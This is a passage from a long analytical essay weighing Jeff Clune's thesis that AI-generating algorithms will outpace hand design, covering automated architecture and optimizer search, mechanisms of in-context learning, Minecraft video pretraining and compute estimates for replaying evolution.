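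But most of the changes that failed these tests were human inventions. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests in 2026 with 19 newer changes, nearly all of them designed by hand, in models with 1.2 billion weights. Six scored nominally better than the standard recipe, but only two still did after a correction for the number of tests. So the hand-designed parts in today's models come from a large, slow search in which researchers propose changes and most of them fail. People did design the transformer, but the few successes are weak evidence of how efficient human design is. The low success rate is, if anything, a reason to automate the process.

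### An optimizer found by search

Optimizers should be easier to search for, since they take only a few lines of code. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a search over short programs produced the optimizer Lion. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses the second to adjust the size of each step. Lion keeps only the average of the gradient, which saves memory, and uses only its sign. If the averaged gradient is 0.002 for one weight and $-5$ for another, Lion moves the two by the same amount in opposite directions.

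Lion trained image-generating diffusion models to a given quality with up to 2.3 times less compute than Adam. On language modelling, its performance was similar to Adam's or better. The paper also reports cases where the gains were small or not statistically significant. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. An algorithm found by automated search therefore reached production, but it did not change how most developers train language models.

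A more recent search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at steps based on signs, but kept Adam's adjustment. That two searches found sign-based steps is some evidence that the idea is sound. But the 2025 search scored candidates on runs of just 500 training steps, and the winner reacts faster to recent gradients than Adam does, which may suit short runs better than long ones.

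### What survives in current models

The searched design with the widest use is probably one that few people think of as searched. In 2017 researchers at Google looked for new activation functions automatically and found Swish, which multiplies a number $z$ by a smooth switch between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Others had proposed the same formula by hand. A person also designed SwiGLU, the component in the standard recipe that multiplies the output of Swish by a second set of values computed from the same input. Tests by Narang and colleagues suggest that nearly all of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU came from this multiplication, known as gating. Swish alone had a final loss of 1.847, no better than ReLU's 1.838, while SwiGLU reached 1.789. The same gated arrangement with a hand-designed function in place of Swish reached 1.792.

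Primer's squared ReLU has also survived, and NVIDIA has used it in several Nemotron models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on twelve benchmarks from 48.3 to 48.8 percent at 1.2 billion weights, which was not significant after correction, and from 49.9 to 50.8 percent in a single run at 3 billion. That is a respectable result against a recipe that already had SwiGLU, but it falls far short of cutting training compute to a quarter.

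Architecture search now plays a smaller role. For its Llama-Nemotron models of 2025, NVIDIA took Meta's hand-designed, already trained Llama 3 models and used a search to choose more efficient replacements for individual layers, so that the models would run faster. The most visible move away from the AdamW optimizer was to another hand-designed one, when Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model of 2025, with a variant of Muon. The leading closed models may contain parts found by search that outsiders don't know about, but in the open ones automated search has supplied small pieces and adjustments rather than the main design.

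### What a nested search costs

A common explanation is that outer-loop search has required too much compute. If the outer loop tries $N$ candidates and each takes $C$ operations to train, the search takes $N \times C$ operations. Suppose a full training run takes $10^{26}$ operations and the search tries 1,000 designs. The search then takes $10^{29}$ operations, a thousand times as many as training the model it is meant to improve. If each design also needs its own tuning, as the 25 attempts to rescue the Universal Transformer suggest it might, the total grows by another factor of about 25.

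The usual remedy is to test small. At a thousandth of the scale, each candidate takes $10^{23}$ operations and the whole search takes $10^{26}$, the same as one full run. More generally, if the tests use a fraction $f$ of the full compute, the winning design cuts training compute by a factor of $s$, and the developer trains $K$ full models with it, the search pays for itself when

$$N f < K\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

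With $N=1{,}000$ and $f=1/1{,}000$, a design that halves the cost of training breaks even after two full runs.

All of this assumes that a design that wins at small scale also works well at full scale, and the evidence for that is mixed. Primer's two main changes kept their advantage as the models grew. But the evolved program also widened one part of the network, which helped greatly at about 35 million weights and much less in larger models. The team therefore left that change out of the version they recommended.

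Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption by retraining some of their 1.2-billion-weight models at 3 billion. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline still did so, and two that had done badly still did badly. Small tests could therefore separate good changes from bad ones, but they were much less reliable for finding the best. Of the seven good changes, the ones ranked first and sixth at the smaller size swapped places at the larger. With seven cases and one run of each, chance could easily account for the changes in ranking. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had passed the correction at 1.2 billion, broke down during training in all three attempts at 3 billion, which is harder to attribute to chance. The larger models were only two and a half times the size, a far smaller step than a thousandfold increase in compute.

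Noise becomes a bigger problem as the number of candidates grows. When the team trained the same baseline three times, average accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.002. If an outer loop tests 1,000 designs once each, and all are exactly as good as the baseline, the luckiest will still appear about 0.007 better, which is larger than most of the gains the team measured. Retraining the top candidates helps, and the Primer team did this with its top 100, but it has to be done at a scale similar to the one at which the design will be used.

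The score used to select candidates can also be misleading. The searches for the Evolved Transformer and Primer both scored candidates by how well they predicted text. One of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler one. It made prediction loss only 2.4 percent worse, but accuracy on the benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points. An outer loop that used only loss would have scored this change almost as well as the original.

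### Whether cost explains the record

A defender of the thesis can say that hand design has done better only while outer-loop search required too much compute. Clune gave this answer in advance and pointed to ways of reducing the compute needed, such as models that predict a design's performance without training it.

Architecture search now takes much less compute. Zoph and Le's search for image networks ran on 800 GPUs for either two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), or 28 days, according to *AutoML* (2019), which is 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days. *AutoML* reports that a later method, ENAS, needed about ten hours on one GPU for the same image benchmark, because its candidates shared weights instead of each training from scratch. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000. It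 puts the cost of its own search, which gave slightly better results in three of four comparisons, at about $1,250.

These figures make the simple version of the reply hard to believe. An outlay of $150,000 is small next to the $2.75 million it took to train the flagship Olmo 3 model, and the leading companies spend far more. Primer's search took roughly 27,500 TPU hours. The 1.9-billion-weight transformer it was compared with took about 71,800 hours on newer chips, and Primer needed only a third as much, so a single training run would have saved more computing than the search used. If money for computing had been the only obstacle, companies should have been running such searches routinely by 2022 and using the results.

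A narrower version of the argument is more defensible. Searching near the transformer with small models takes little compute and finds small improvements. It still takes a lot of compute to test designs at a scale where the rankings are reliable, in a space wide enough to contain something as different from the transformer as the transformer was from recurrent networks. Nobody has done that, so the failure of smaller searches to find such a design is not strong evidence that a larger one would fail, nor is it evidence that one would succeed. The random starts in the Evolved Transformer trials and the unstable programs in Primer's space both suggest that a wide search could take an enormous amount of compute.

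The record since 2019 is weak evidence against the trend claim. It would be much stronger evidence if developers had tried learned architectures at full scale and gone back to hand-made ones, but they have not. The record counts more against the speed claim, because the trend may be real but too slow to affect which path wins.

An experiment could test the narrower reply. Researchers would give an automated search and a human team the same total compute, counting failed experiments, and then repeat the contest with ten and a hundred times as much. The problem should be one for which nobody has a good design yet, because the human team would already know about the transformer. If limited compute is holding search back, the searched designs should gain on the human ones as compute increases and eventually outperform them. If the gap stays the same, the search lacks something else, perhaps a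 better way to represent designs.

The reply also implies that parts that take little compute to test should be automated first. Activation functions and data proportions fit this reasonably well, but optimizers don't. Anyone can try a new optimizer on a small model, and Lion has been public since 2023, yet developers still mostly train language models with optimizers that people wrote. A defender could answer that testing an optimizer takes a lot of compute after all, because its advantage appears only over a long run. In that case, a search that scored its candidates on long runs should find an optimizer that large developers adopt over AdamW and Muon.

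## In-context learning as a learning algorithm that nobody designed

Developers still train language models with optimizers that people wrote. But after training, a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its input, with no optimizer running and no change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, gives a defender of Clune's thesis a better argument than anything in the record of automated search. The second pillar of his thesis was learning the learning algorithm. If pretraining is an outer loop, and the network it produces learns new tasks by a procedure that no one wrote, then language models have already achieved part of this.

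### GPT-3 as a meta-learner

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and described its training as a form of meta-learning. In the outer loop, pretraining gives the network a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", takes place while the network reads a single input. Ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task within one passage, such as a column of sums, and a network that recognizes the task predicts the rest of the passage better.

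The team typically put between 10 and 100 examples of a task into the input, as many as would fit in 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3 percent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with many. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones. Until then, adapting a language model to a task had usually meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and updating the weights by gradient descent. For many uses, people now write a prompt instead, so a learned procedure has replaced a hand-designed one, as the trend claim predicts.

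It was not clear whether GPT-3 had learned anything new from the examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues thought it might be doing anything from recognising a task it had met in training to learning a skill from scratch. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach a language. Unscrambling words, or using an invented word after reading its definition, looks more like learning from the prompt. They defined meta-learning broadly enough to cover both, but the argument for Clune's thesis is much stronger if the network learns new tasks than if it only recognises familiar ones.

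### Gradient descent inside attention

One proposed mechanism for in-context learning is gradient descent, which would make it real learning of a familiar kind. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

Take the task of fitting a line $y=wx$ to two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and then predicting $y$ for $x=3$. The right answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from $w=0$ and, with step size $\eta=0.2$ and $N=2$ examples, changes $w$ by

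$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i=\frac{0.2}{2}\,(2\cdot 1+4\cdot 2)=1.$$

The prediction for $x=3$ is therefore 3 after one step. A second step raises $w$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

An attention layer can compute the same prediction without storing $w$. Attention compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each other position, then adds up the "values" at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches. Suppose each example is one token holding both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the layer uses $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value and 3 as the query. The matches are $1\cdot 3=3$ and $2\cdot 3=6$. The weighted sum of the values is $2\cdot 3+4\cdot 6=30$, and multiplying by $\eta/N=0.1$ gives 3, as before. Gradient descent adds up the products $y_ix_i$ and then multiplies the sum by the new $x$, whereas attention multiplies each $x_i$ by the new $x$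 before adding.

The layer also updates the examples, subtracting from each $y_i$ what the new line would predict. That leaves 1 and 2. A second layer applies the same operation to these remainders and adds $0.1\,(1\cdot 3+2\cdot 6)=1.5$, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer adds another step. (The actual construction carries the prediction with a minus sign and flips it at the end.)

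This requires linear attention, which omits the softmax, the function that normally turns the matches into positive weights adding up to one. Someone also has to set the weights by hand, so von Oswald and colleagues checked whether training would find the same solution. They trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and used only once. Except for a difference in scale, the trained weights closely matched the hand-built ones. Averaging the two sets worked equally well, and the trained and hand-built layers got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at every step. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a later, related proof that the best possible transformer for the problem performs one step of gradient descent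 with an adjustment for direction.

So an outer loop can find a learning algorithm that nobody specified, and even improve on the textbook version. But the algorithm it found was close to one that people already had. The networks were small and trained only on regression problems. A standard softmax layer with one attention head couldn't match gradient descent, although adding a second head helped a great deal. The idea that language models learn in a similar way was a hypothesis.

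### Working out which task it is

A second account explains in-context learning as inference about what kind of text the network is reading. Documents tend to keep to a subject and a form, so predicting them well requires working out what these are. A short biography, for instance, often goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call such a regularity a latent concept. If the input states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 considers "Polish" the most likely next word. On their account, the network's prediction is an average over concepts $c$, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

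$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name followed by "was" leads to an occupation 80 percent of the time and to a nationality 20 percent of the time, and that each example in the prompt is ten times as likely under the nationality concept as under the occupation concept. One example raises the probability of the nationality concept from 0.2 to $2/(2+0.8)$, or about 0.71. A second raises it to about 0.96.

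Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified artificial language, these predictions become optimal as the examples accumulate, provided that the right concept is distinct enough from the others. This holds even though prompts look unlike the training text, where few biographies jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof also assumes that the right concept was among those that generated the training text, so it describes a network choosing among tasks it already knows, which is the less impressive end of the range that Brown and colleagues described.

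The choice can be quite flexible, though. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was given several small prediction problems in one prompt. Its errors fell within each problem and also from one problem to the next. GPT-3 began with a bias towards positive, rising functions, but this bias shifted to fit the problems in the prompt, so earlier problems improved its in-context learning on later ones.

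Tests of the Bayesian account have given conflicting results. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function missing from their pretraining. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break a rule that Bayesian learners must obey when the order of the data carries no information: before new data arrive, a learner can't expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction. The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can be compatible, since one describes which answer the network reaches and the other how it gets there. On a regression problem with no noise and enough examples, both lead to the same line.

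### Tests on real language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that even if some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, ordinary pretraining may not produce them. They looked for signs of gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and found few.

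One of their arguments is that, at LLaMA's size, the hand-built construction would need more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction, and two matrices full of nonzero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros.

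Their argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but in-context learning depends heavily on order. A defender can reply that a language model reads from left to right, so it might update after each example, which would make the order matter. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes an analysis of transformers restricted to reading this way that found an algorithm of this kind. But Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA with versions of gradient descent that depend on order, and in-context learning was still much more sensitive to it.

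Finally, they gave LLaMA up to eight examples in its input and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The ten most likely next words overlapped less between the two methods than between two in-context runs with the examples in a different order. This is good evidence against the strong claim that reading examples is equivalent to fine-tuning on them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network fits some small internal model by gradient descent, because nobody knows where in LLaMA such a model would be. The team tried two likely places and acknowledged that they could not search every possible place.

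A defender of Clune's thesis can accept nearly all of this. Shen and colleagues doubt that the procedure is gradient descent, but they don't dispute that it improves the model's answers. If it is something else, the outer loop has produced an algorithm less like the ones people write. In most of their tests, in-context learning also beat fine-tuning on the same few examples. Fine-tuned LLaMA classified news stories with 42 percent accuracy after eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 percent, roughly what in-context learning achieved with far fewer. Their explanation for the gap is less helpful to the thesis, because they suggest that the model may recognise the task from the examples and then rely on what it learned about that task in training.

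Later work has not settled the matter. Language models can improve their answers when given their earlier attempts and the score of each. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, proved that attention can combine such attempts in much the same way as the reinforcement-learning rule that Zoph and Le used to train their controller, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Beyond the Black Box* still lists the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

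### The data that produce the ability

Researchers know more about the conditions for in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, with a final character for the network to label. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise them. At test time, the team randomly assigned labels to characters the network had never seen, so it could work out the answer only from the examples in the sequence.

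Networks learned in context when the training characters came in bursts, with the same one appearing several times in a sequence, and when there were many different characters, each rare. It also helped to give a character several possible labels and to show it in different people's handwriting. These properties made memorising harder or less useful. Natural language has similar properties. A rare name may be absent from most documents but appear a dozen times in one, and many words change meaning with context.

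In most of these experiments, networks that learned well in context were bad at remembering labels in their weights, and vice versa. They did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequency roughly inversely proportional to rank. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern. The tasks in this outer loop came from the people who wrote the text, although nobody arranged language this way to train neural networks.

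The hand-designed architecture also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks of the same size didn't learn in context from the data that worked for transformers. Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, did learn in context when trained on an artificial language. *Nested Learning* (2025) argues for a broad definition of in-context learning that covers any model that adapts to its input, whatever its architecture.

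### Systems trained to learn

Other researchers have built outer loops whose stated purpose is to produce a learner. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made new tasks from a standard set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images with random mixing matrices and shuffling the labels. A transformer read a sequence of images and labels from one task and predicted each image's label from the examples before it.

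When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them. With more tasks, it learned to identify which training task it was facing, and improved only on those tasks. Past about 8,000 tasks, large enough networks also began to improve on tasks they had never seen. A network trained only on scrambled digits reached 62 percent accuracy on pictures of clothing after 99 examples, compared with 51 percent for ordinary gradient descent in one pass through the same examples. On CIFAR-10's small photographs it reached only 19 percent, compared with 15 for gradient descent and 10 for guessing. This is the clearest evidence that a transformer can go beyond recognising tasks, and it suggests that whether it does so depends on the variety of training tasks. It doesn't show whether pretraining text has enough of the right kind of variety.

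DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, applied the same idea to action. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, many with hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. AdA gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them, so experimenting early can improve its later tries. It adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without any change to its weights.

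AdA comes closer to an AI-GA than a language model does, because an automatic filter kept choosing tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. But people designed the space of tasks and chose Muesli as the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the outer loop. They also chose the transformer memory, after finding that a plain recurrent network couldn't adapt in this world. For the first four billion steps, AdA learned partly from a smaller agent the team had already trained.

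In both systems the learned algorithm exists only in the network's activations. In *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe an outer loop that instead produced a rule for changing weights. In reinforcement learning, a hand-written formula normally determines how an agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a second neural network, which started out random. They had many agents learn with this rule, each in its own environment, measured how well the agents did, and changed the rule to improve their performance. The agents also made some predictions that had no assigned meaning, and how to use them had to be learned as part of the rule.

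A version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games also worked on two other families of games and simulated worlds that were absent from its training. On a range of benchmarks, the learned rules beat or came close to the best hand-designed ones, and performance rose as the team added more environments. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions, which estimate future reward. Of all the systems here, this one best fits Clune's second pillar, because it produced a learning algorithm that does the same job as human-made ones and can train new agents from scratch. It adds little to the argument about language models, because the published results are for games and simulated worlds.

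### Prediction as an outer objective

Critics of the language-model argument can object that nobody trained GPT-3 to learn. Its outer loop rewarded prediction, whereas the outer loop in meta-learning proper rewards performance after learning, as in the earlier formula for $J(m)$.

The two objectives are closer than this suggests. Kirsch and colleagues trained their network to minimise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},x_j),\,y_j\big)\right],$$

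where $D_{1:j-1}$ is the examples so far, $f_\theta$ is the network's prediction for the next one and $\ell$ is its error. This has the same form as pretraining, which also scores the prediction of each item from everything before it. If a document contains ten examples of a task, the error on the tenth is the error after learning from nine. The main difference is in the data, since every sequence in the experiment was a learning problem and most sentences are not.

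The objection still has some force, because training on prediction rewards in-context learning only while it is the best way to predict. In some of the experiments by Chan and colleagues, networks that had started to learn in context lost the ability later in training, as they came to rely on labels stored in their weights. An outer loop that tested the networks on new characters would have penalised them for losing it.

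Clune cannot easily insist on a direct objective, because he had argued against rewarding intelligence directly, and his main precedent is evolution, which produced learning brains as a by-product. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the algorithm inside a network can be quite different from the one that trained it, for example in its learning rate and built-in assumptions.

### Learning that ends with the context

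A language model loses what it learned in context once that context is gone. A user can save the text and supply it again, but the model must process it again, and everything it needs must fit in the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a "static" form of meta-learning because the examples never affect the weights.

Keeping weights fixed during a task doesn't disqualify in-context learning by Clune's 2019 standards, because the recurrent learners he favoured did the same. But he liked their resemblance to brains, and brains keep what they learn for decades. Kirsch and colleagues found that the amount of memory available to a network limited how well it learned more than its number of weights did. In-context learning may therefore suit short tasks but not learning that must build up over years. An AI-GA that keeps gathering skills would need some way to make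 them permanent, as Oh and colleagues' rule does.

### How much gradient descent still does

The remaining objection is that gradient descent, which people designed, does nearly all the computing. This is certainly true. GPT-3's pretraining took several thousand petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second. At about two operations per weight per token, reading a full input takes roughly $7\times10^{14}$ operations, so pretraining used several hundred million times as many. But an outer loop should use far more computation than one run of its inner loop, as evolution did, and Clune never proposed removing the hand-written algorithm at the outermost level.

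A bigger problem for the thesis is that much of the learning still happens through gradient descent rather than in context. On TriviaQA, adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by only about seven points. The later stages of Olmo 3's training also changed its weights by gradient descent. Even Oh and colleagues' rule uses gradient descent twice, once to train agents on a learned objective and once to improve that objective.

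In-context learning has therefore taken over one job, adapting a trained model to the task at hand, though developers still use gradient descent for anything the model should retain. This modestly supports the trend claim. It supports the speed claim much less, because the learned algorithm arose inside a system that people had designed, from text that people had written.

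## Whether training on human data is a shortcut past evolution

People could write that text only because evolution had already produced people. A defender of Clune's thesis can therefore treat human writing as the output of one long open-ended search, and pretraining as a way to use the output without running the search again. Step by step, this shortcut reply goes as follows:

1. Biological evolution, followed by human culture, was an open-ended process that produced general intelligence.
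2. Human text and video record much of what the process achieved.
3. A model trained on this record can acquire much of the achievement without repeating the process.
4. An AI-GA that starts from such a model therefore needs far less computation than one that starts from nothing.
5. So the success of pretrained models makes it more likely that an AI-GA will produce general AI, and that it will do so first.

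The last step is the weakest, because anyone can start from a pretrained model, including researchers on the manual path.

### From optional aid to fourth pillar

Clune already made a mild form of the reply in his 2019 paper, where he suggested that human data could "catalyze" the environments pillar. But he also hypothesized that general AI could arise entirely in virtual worlds and learn about ours afterwards, for instance in a robot body. UBC Computer Science (2021) reported that he thought POET, his generator of obstacle courses, might point to a different shortcut, and that he wanted researchers to "get out of our own way".

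By 2022 Clune was writing of "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets", a phrase that *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) quotes from him. In an interview the next year, he said he had recently added pretraining on human data to the three pillars as a fourth, which would speed up the process. An agent could learn from people how to drive or use a computer, catch up with them, and then go further on its own. When he announced his company Recursive in May 2026, he cited the 2019 paper and again called this kind of research likely the fastest path.

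The fourth pillar reverses the order Clune had in mind in his 2019 paper, because the system now learns about the human world first. He allowed for this change in the paper but did not predict it.

Human data may also give direction to a search. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* describes the long-standing problem of getting a search to keep producing things that are both new and interesting to people. Clune had listed the same problem as a major open question in 2019. People produce such things by drawing on what they already know, and pretrained models have absorbed much of that knowledge.

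### Learning Minecraft from videos

The best evidence for the reply comes from a project Clune worked on at OpenAI. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used videos that players had posted online to train a network to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make better and better tools.

A video shows the game but not the keys the player pressed, so the network had no actions to imitate. The team therefore paid people to play and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an "inverse dynamics model", which infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is fairly easy, because if the character leaves the ground, the player probably pressed the jump key. On recordings kept aside for testing, the model identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy.

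The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. After they removed clips with logos, overlaid faces or the wrong game mode, about 70,000 hours remained, or eight years of continuous play. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an estimated action $a_t$. Finally, a network with half a billion weights learned to predict each action from the frames $o_1,\dots,o_t$ up to that point, by minimising

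$$\sum_{t}-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to an action. This is the objective of a language model with actions in place of tokens. Unlike the inverse dynamics model, this network cannot use later frames, because it must play the game itself.

Each hour of paid play therefore yielded about 36 hours of labelled video. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have worked almost as well, and the team estimated that the recordings it actually needed cost about $2,000.

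Without further training, the network could chop down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, which players need for most other tools. But it made only 0.19 tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller version to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than twenty. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, such as logs, planks and iron.

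An agent that started with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. To get one log, a player facing a tree has to attack it 60 times in a row. An agent that chose at random between attacking and not attacking would do this about once in $2^{60}$ (roughly $10^{18}$) attempts, but training lasted only about $1.4\times10^{10}$ frames. The agent that started from the pretrained network got as far as making furnaces. The best agent, which had also imitated a selection of videos for beginners before the reinforcement learning, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. People with the same goal reached these milestones in 57, 15 and 12 percent of games.

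This strongly supports the idea that a record of human behaviour can replace an enormous amount of search. In the 2023 interview, Clune guessed that without pretraining, even a planet-sized computer would probably never have learned to make the pickaxe. His guess is plausible only for ordinary reinforcement learning, which explores more or less at random and was the only alternative the team tested. If it were true of every method that starts from nothing, it would undercut his own argument from evolution. Clune's 2019 paper describes another method, Go-Explore, which keeps a diverse collection of good solutions and solved two Atari games notorious for defeating random exploration. Nobody knows how far such a search would have got in Minecraft with the same budget.

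Baker and colleagues also had to penalise the agent for moving away from the pretrained network's behaviour. When they dropped the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, probably because the agent forgot skills it had not yet had a chance to use. The penalty is harmless while the agent is catching up with people, but it could hold back an agent that is supposed to surpass them.

### How much computation evolution used

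How much the shortcut saves depends on the length of the original route. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate. She assumed that about $10^{16}$ seconds have passed since the first neurons, and that at a typical moment $10^{21}$ animals were alive, each with the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. She put a nematode at $10^4$ operations a second, which gives

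$$10^{16}\times10^{21}\times10^{4}=10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They put all the world's insects at $10^{24}$ neurons, raised this to $10^{25}$ to allow for other animals, and imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year. Depending on how much detail the simulation of a neuron needs, they arrived at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. A year has about $3\times10^7$ seconds, so the total is between $3\times10^{38}$ and $3\times10^{51}$. (The costs per neuron that they list would put the low end a thousand times higher, close to Cotra's figure.)

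Both estimates cover only what happened inside nervous systems, but a simulation of evolution would also need an environment for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to include one. One critic's rough allowance for an environment was too small to change Cotra's total, while simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would raise it to $10^{60}$. Another approach converts the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into operations. At the theoretical minimum energy per operation, this gives $10^{45}$. Ahuja and Schmidt thought the efficiency of the human body was a more realistic rate, and got $2\times10^{40}$.

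| Process | Operations | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| A human life to age 32 | $10^{24}$ | One brain |
| Training of Grok 4 | $5\times10^{26}$ | The largest known training run |
| Evolution, from sunlight | $2\times10^{40}$ | Energy converted at the human body's rate |
| Evolution, from animals | $10^{41}$ | Nervous systems only |
| Evolution, from neurons | $3\times10^{38}$ to $3\times10^{51}$ | Nervous systems only |
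| Evolution, from molecules | $10^{60}$ | The whole Earth |

The figure for Grok 4, a language model from xAI, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Companies may have done larger training runs without disclosing them. Even so, training is much closer in scale to a human life than to evolution. Cotra estimated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3.

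Cotra's estimate of evolution's total computation is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap would take some 20 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a growth rate of 10.7 times a year if better algorithms count as well, which would shorten that to about 14 years. But those algorithms reduce the computation needed to train language models, and may not help a search that imitates evolution. No one can count on either trend lasting that long, because the cost would outgrow the world economy unless computing also became vastly cheaper.

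### What the gap means for the thesis

An AI-GA would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but that no one knew how many. It might be 5, 10 or 25.

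Saving 5 orders of magnitude on Cotra's figure would leave $10^{36}$ operations, two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would leave $10^{31}$, or 20,000 times Grok 4's training compute. Saving 25 would leave a computation that a laptop could finish in an afternoon. Researchers have run far larger evolutionary searches without producing general AI, so nobody has yet found a method that efficient. Clune's 2019 prediction that AI-GAs would save "orders of magnitude" is compatible with all three savings.

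For an AI-GA that starts from nothing, the gap is therefore serious evidence against the speed claim. It is much weaker evidence against the feasibility claim, because a method can work in principle even if enough computing power to run it is decades away.

If an AI-GA starts from a pretrained model, the gap matters much less. But the manual path starts from one too, so the speed claim now depends on how much work each approach has left, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-GA starting from nothing needs $10^{36}$ operations and the manual path needs $10^{30}$. If pretraining reduces these to $10^{29}$ and $10^{28}$, the AI-GA's handicap shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of ten. With computation growing fivefold a year, its delay falls from more than eight years to about a year and a half. In that case the shortcut helps the AI-GA more, although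 both approaches use it. If pretraining instead takes the manual path nearly all the way to general AI but leaves the AI-GA with most of its open-ended search still to do, the handicap could grow.

The shortcut also weakens Clune's main precedent, evolution, which had no human data and so does not cover a search that begins with a model trained on human writing. Human culture is a better precedent, since each generation learns from the records of earlier ones and adds to them. However, people did this with evolved brains, and a pretrained network is a different sort of learner.

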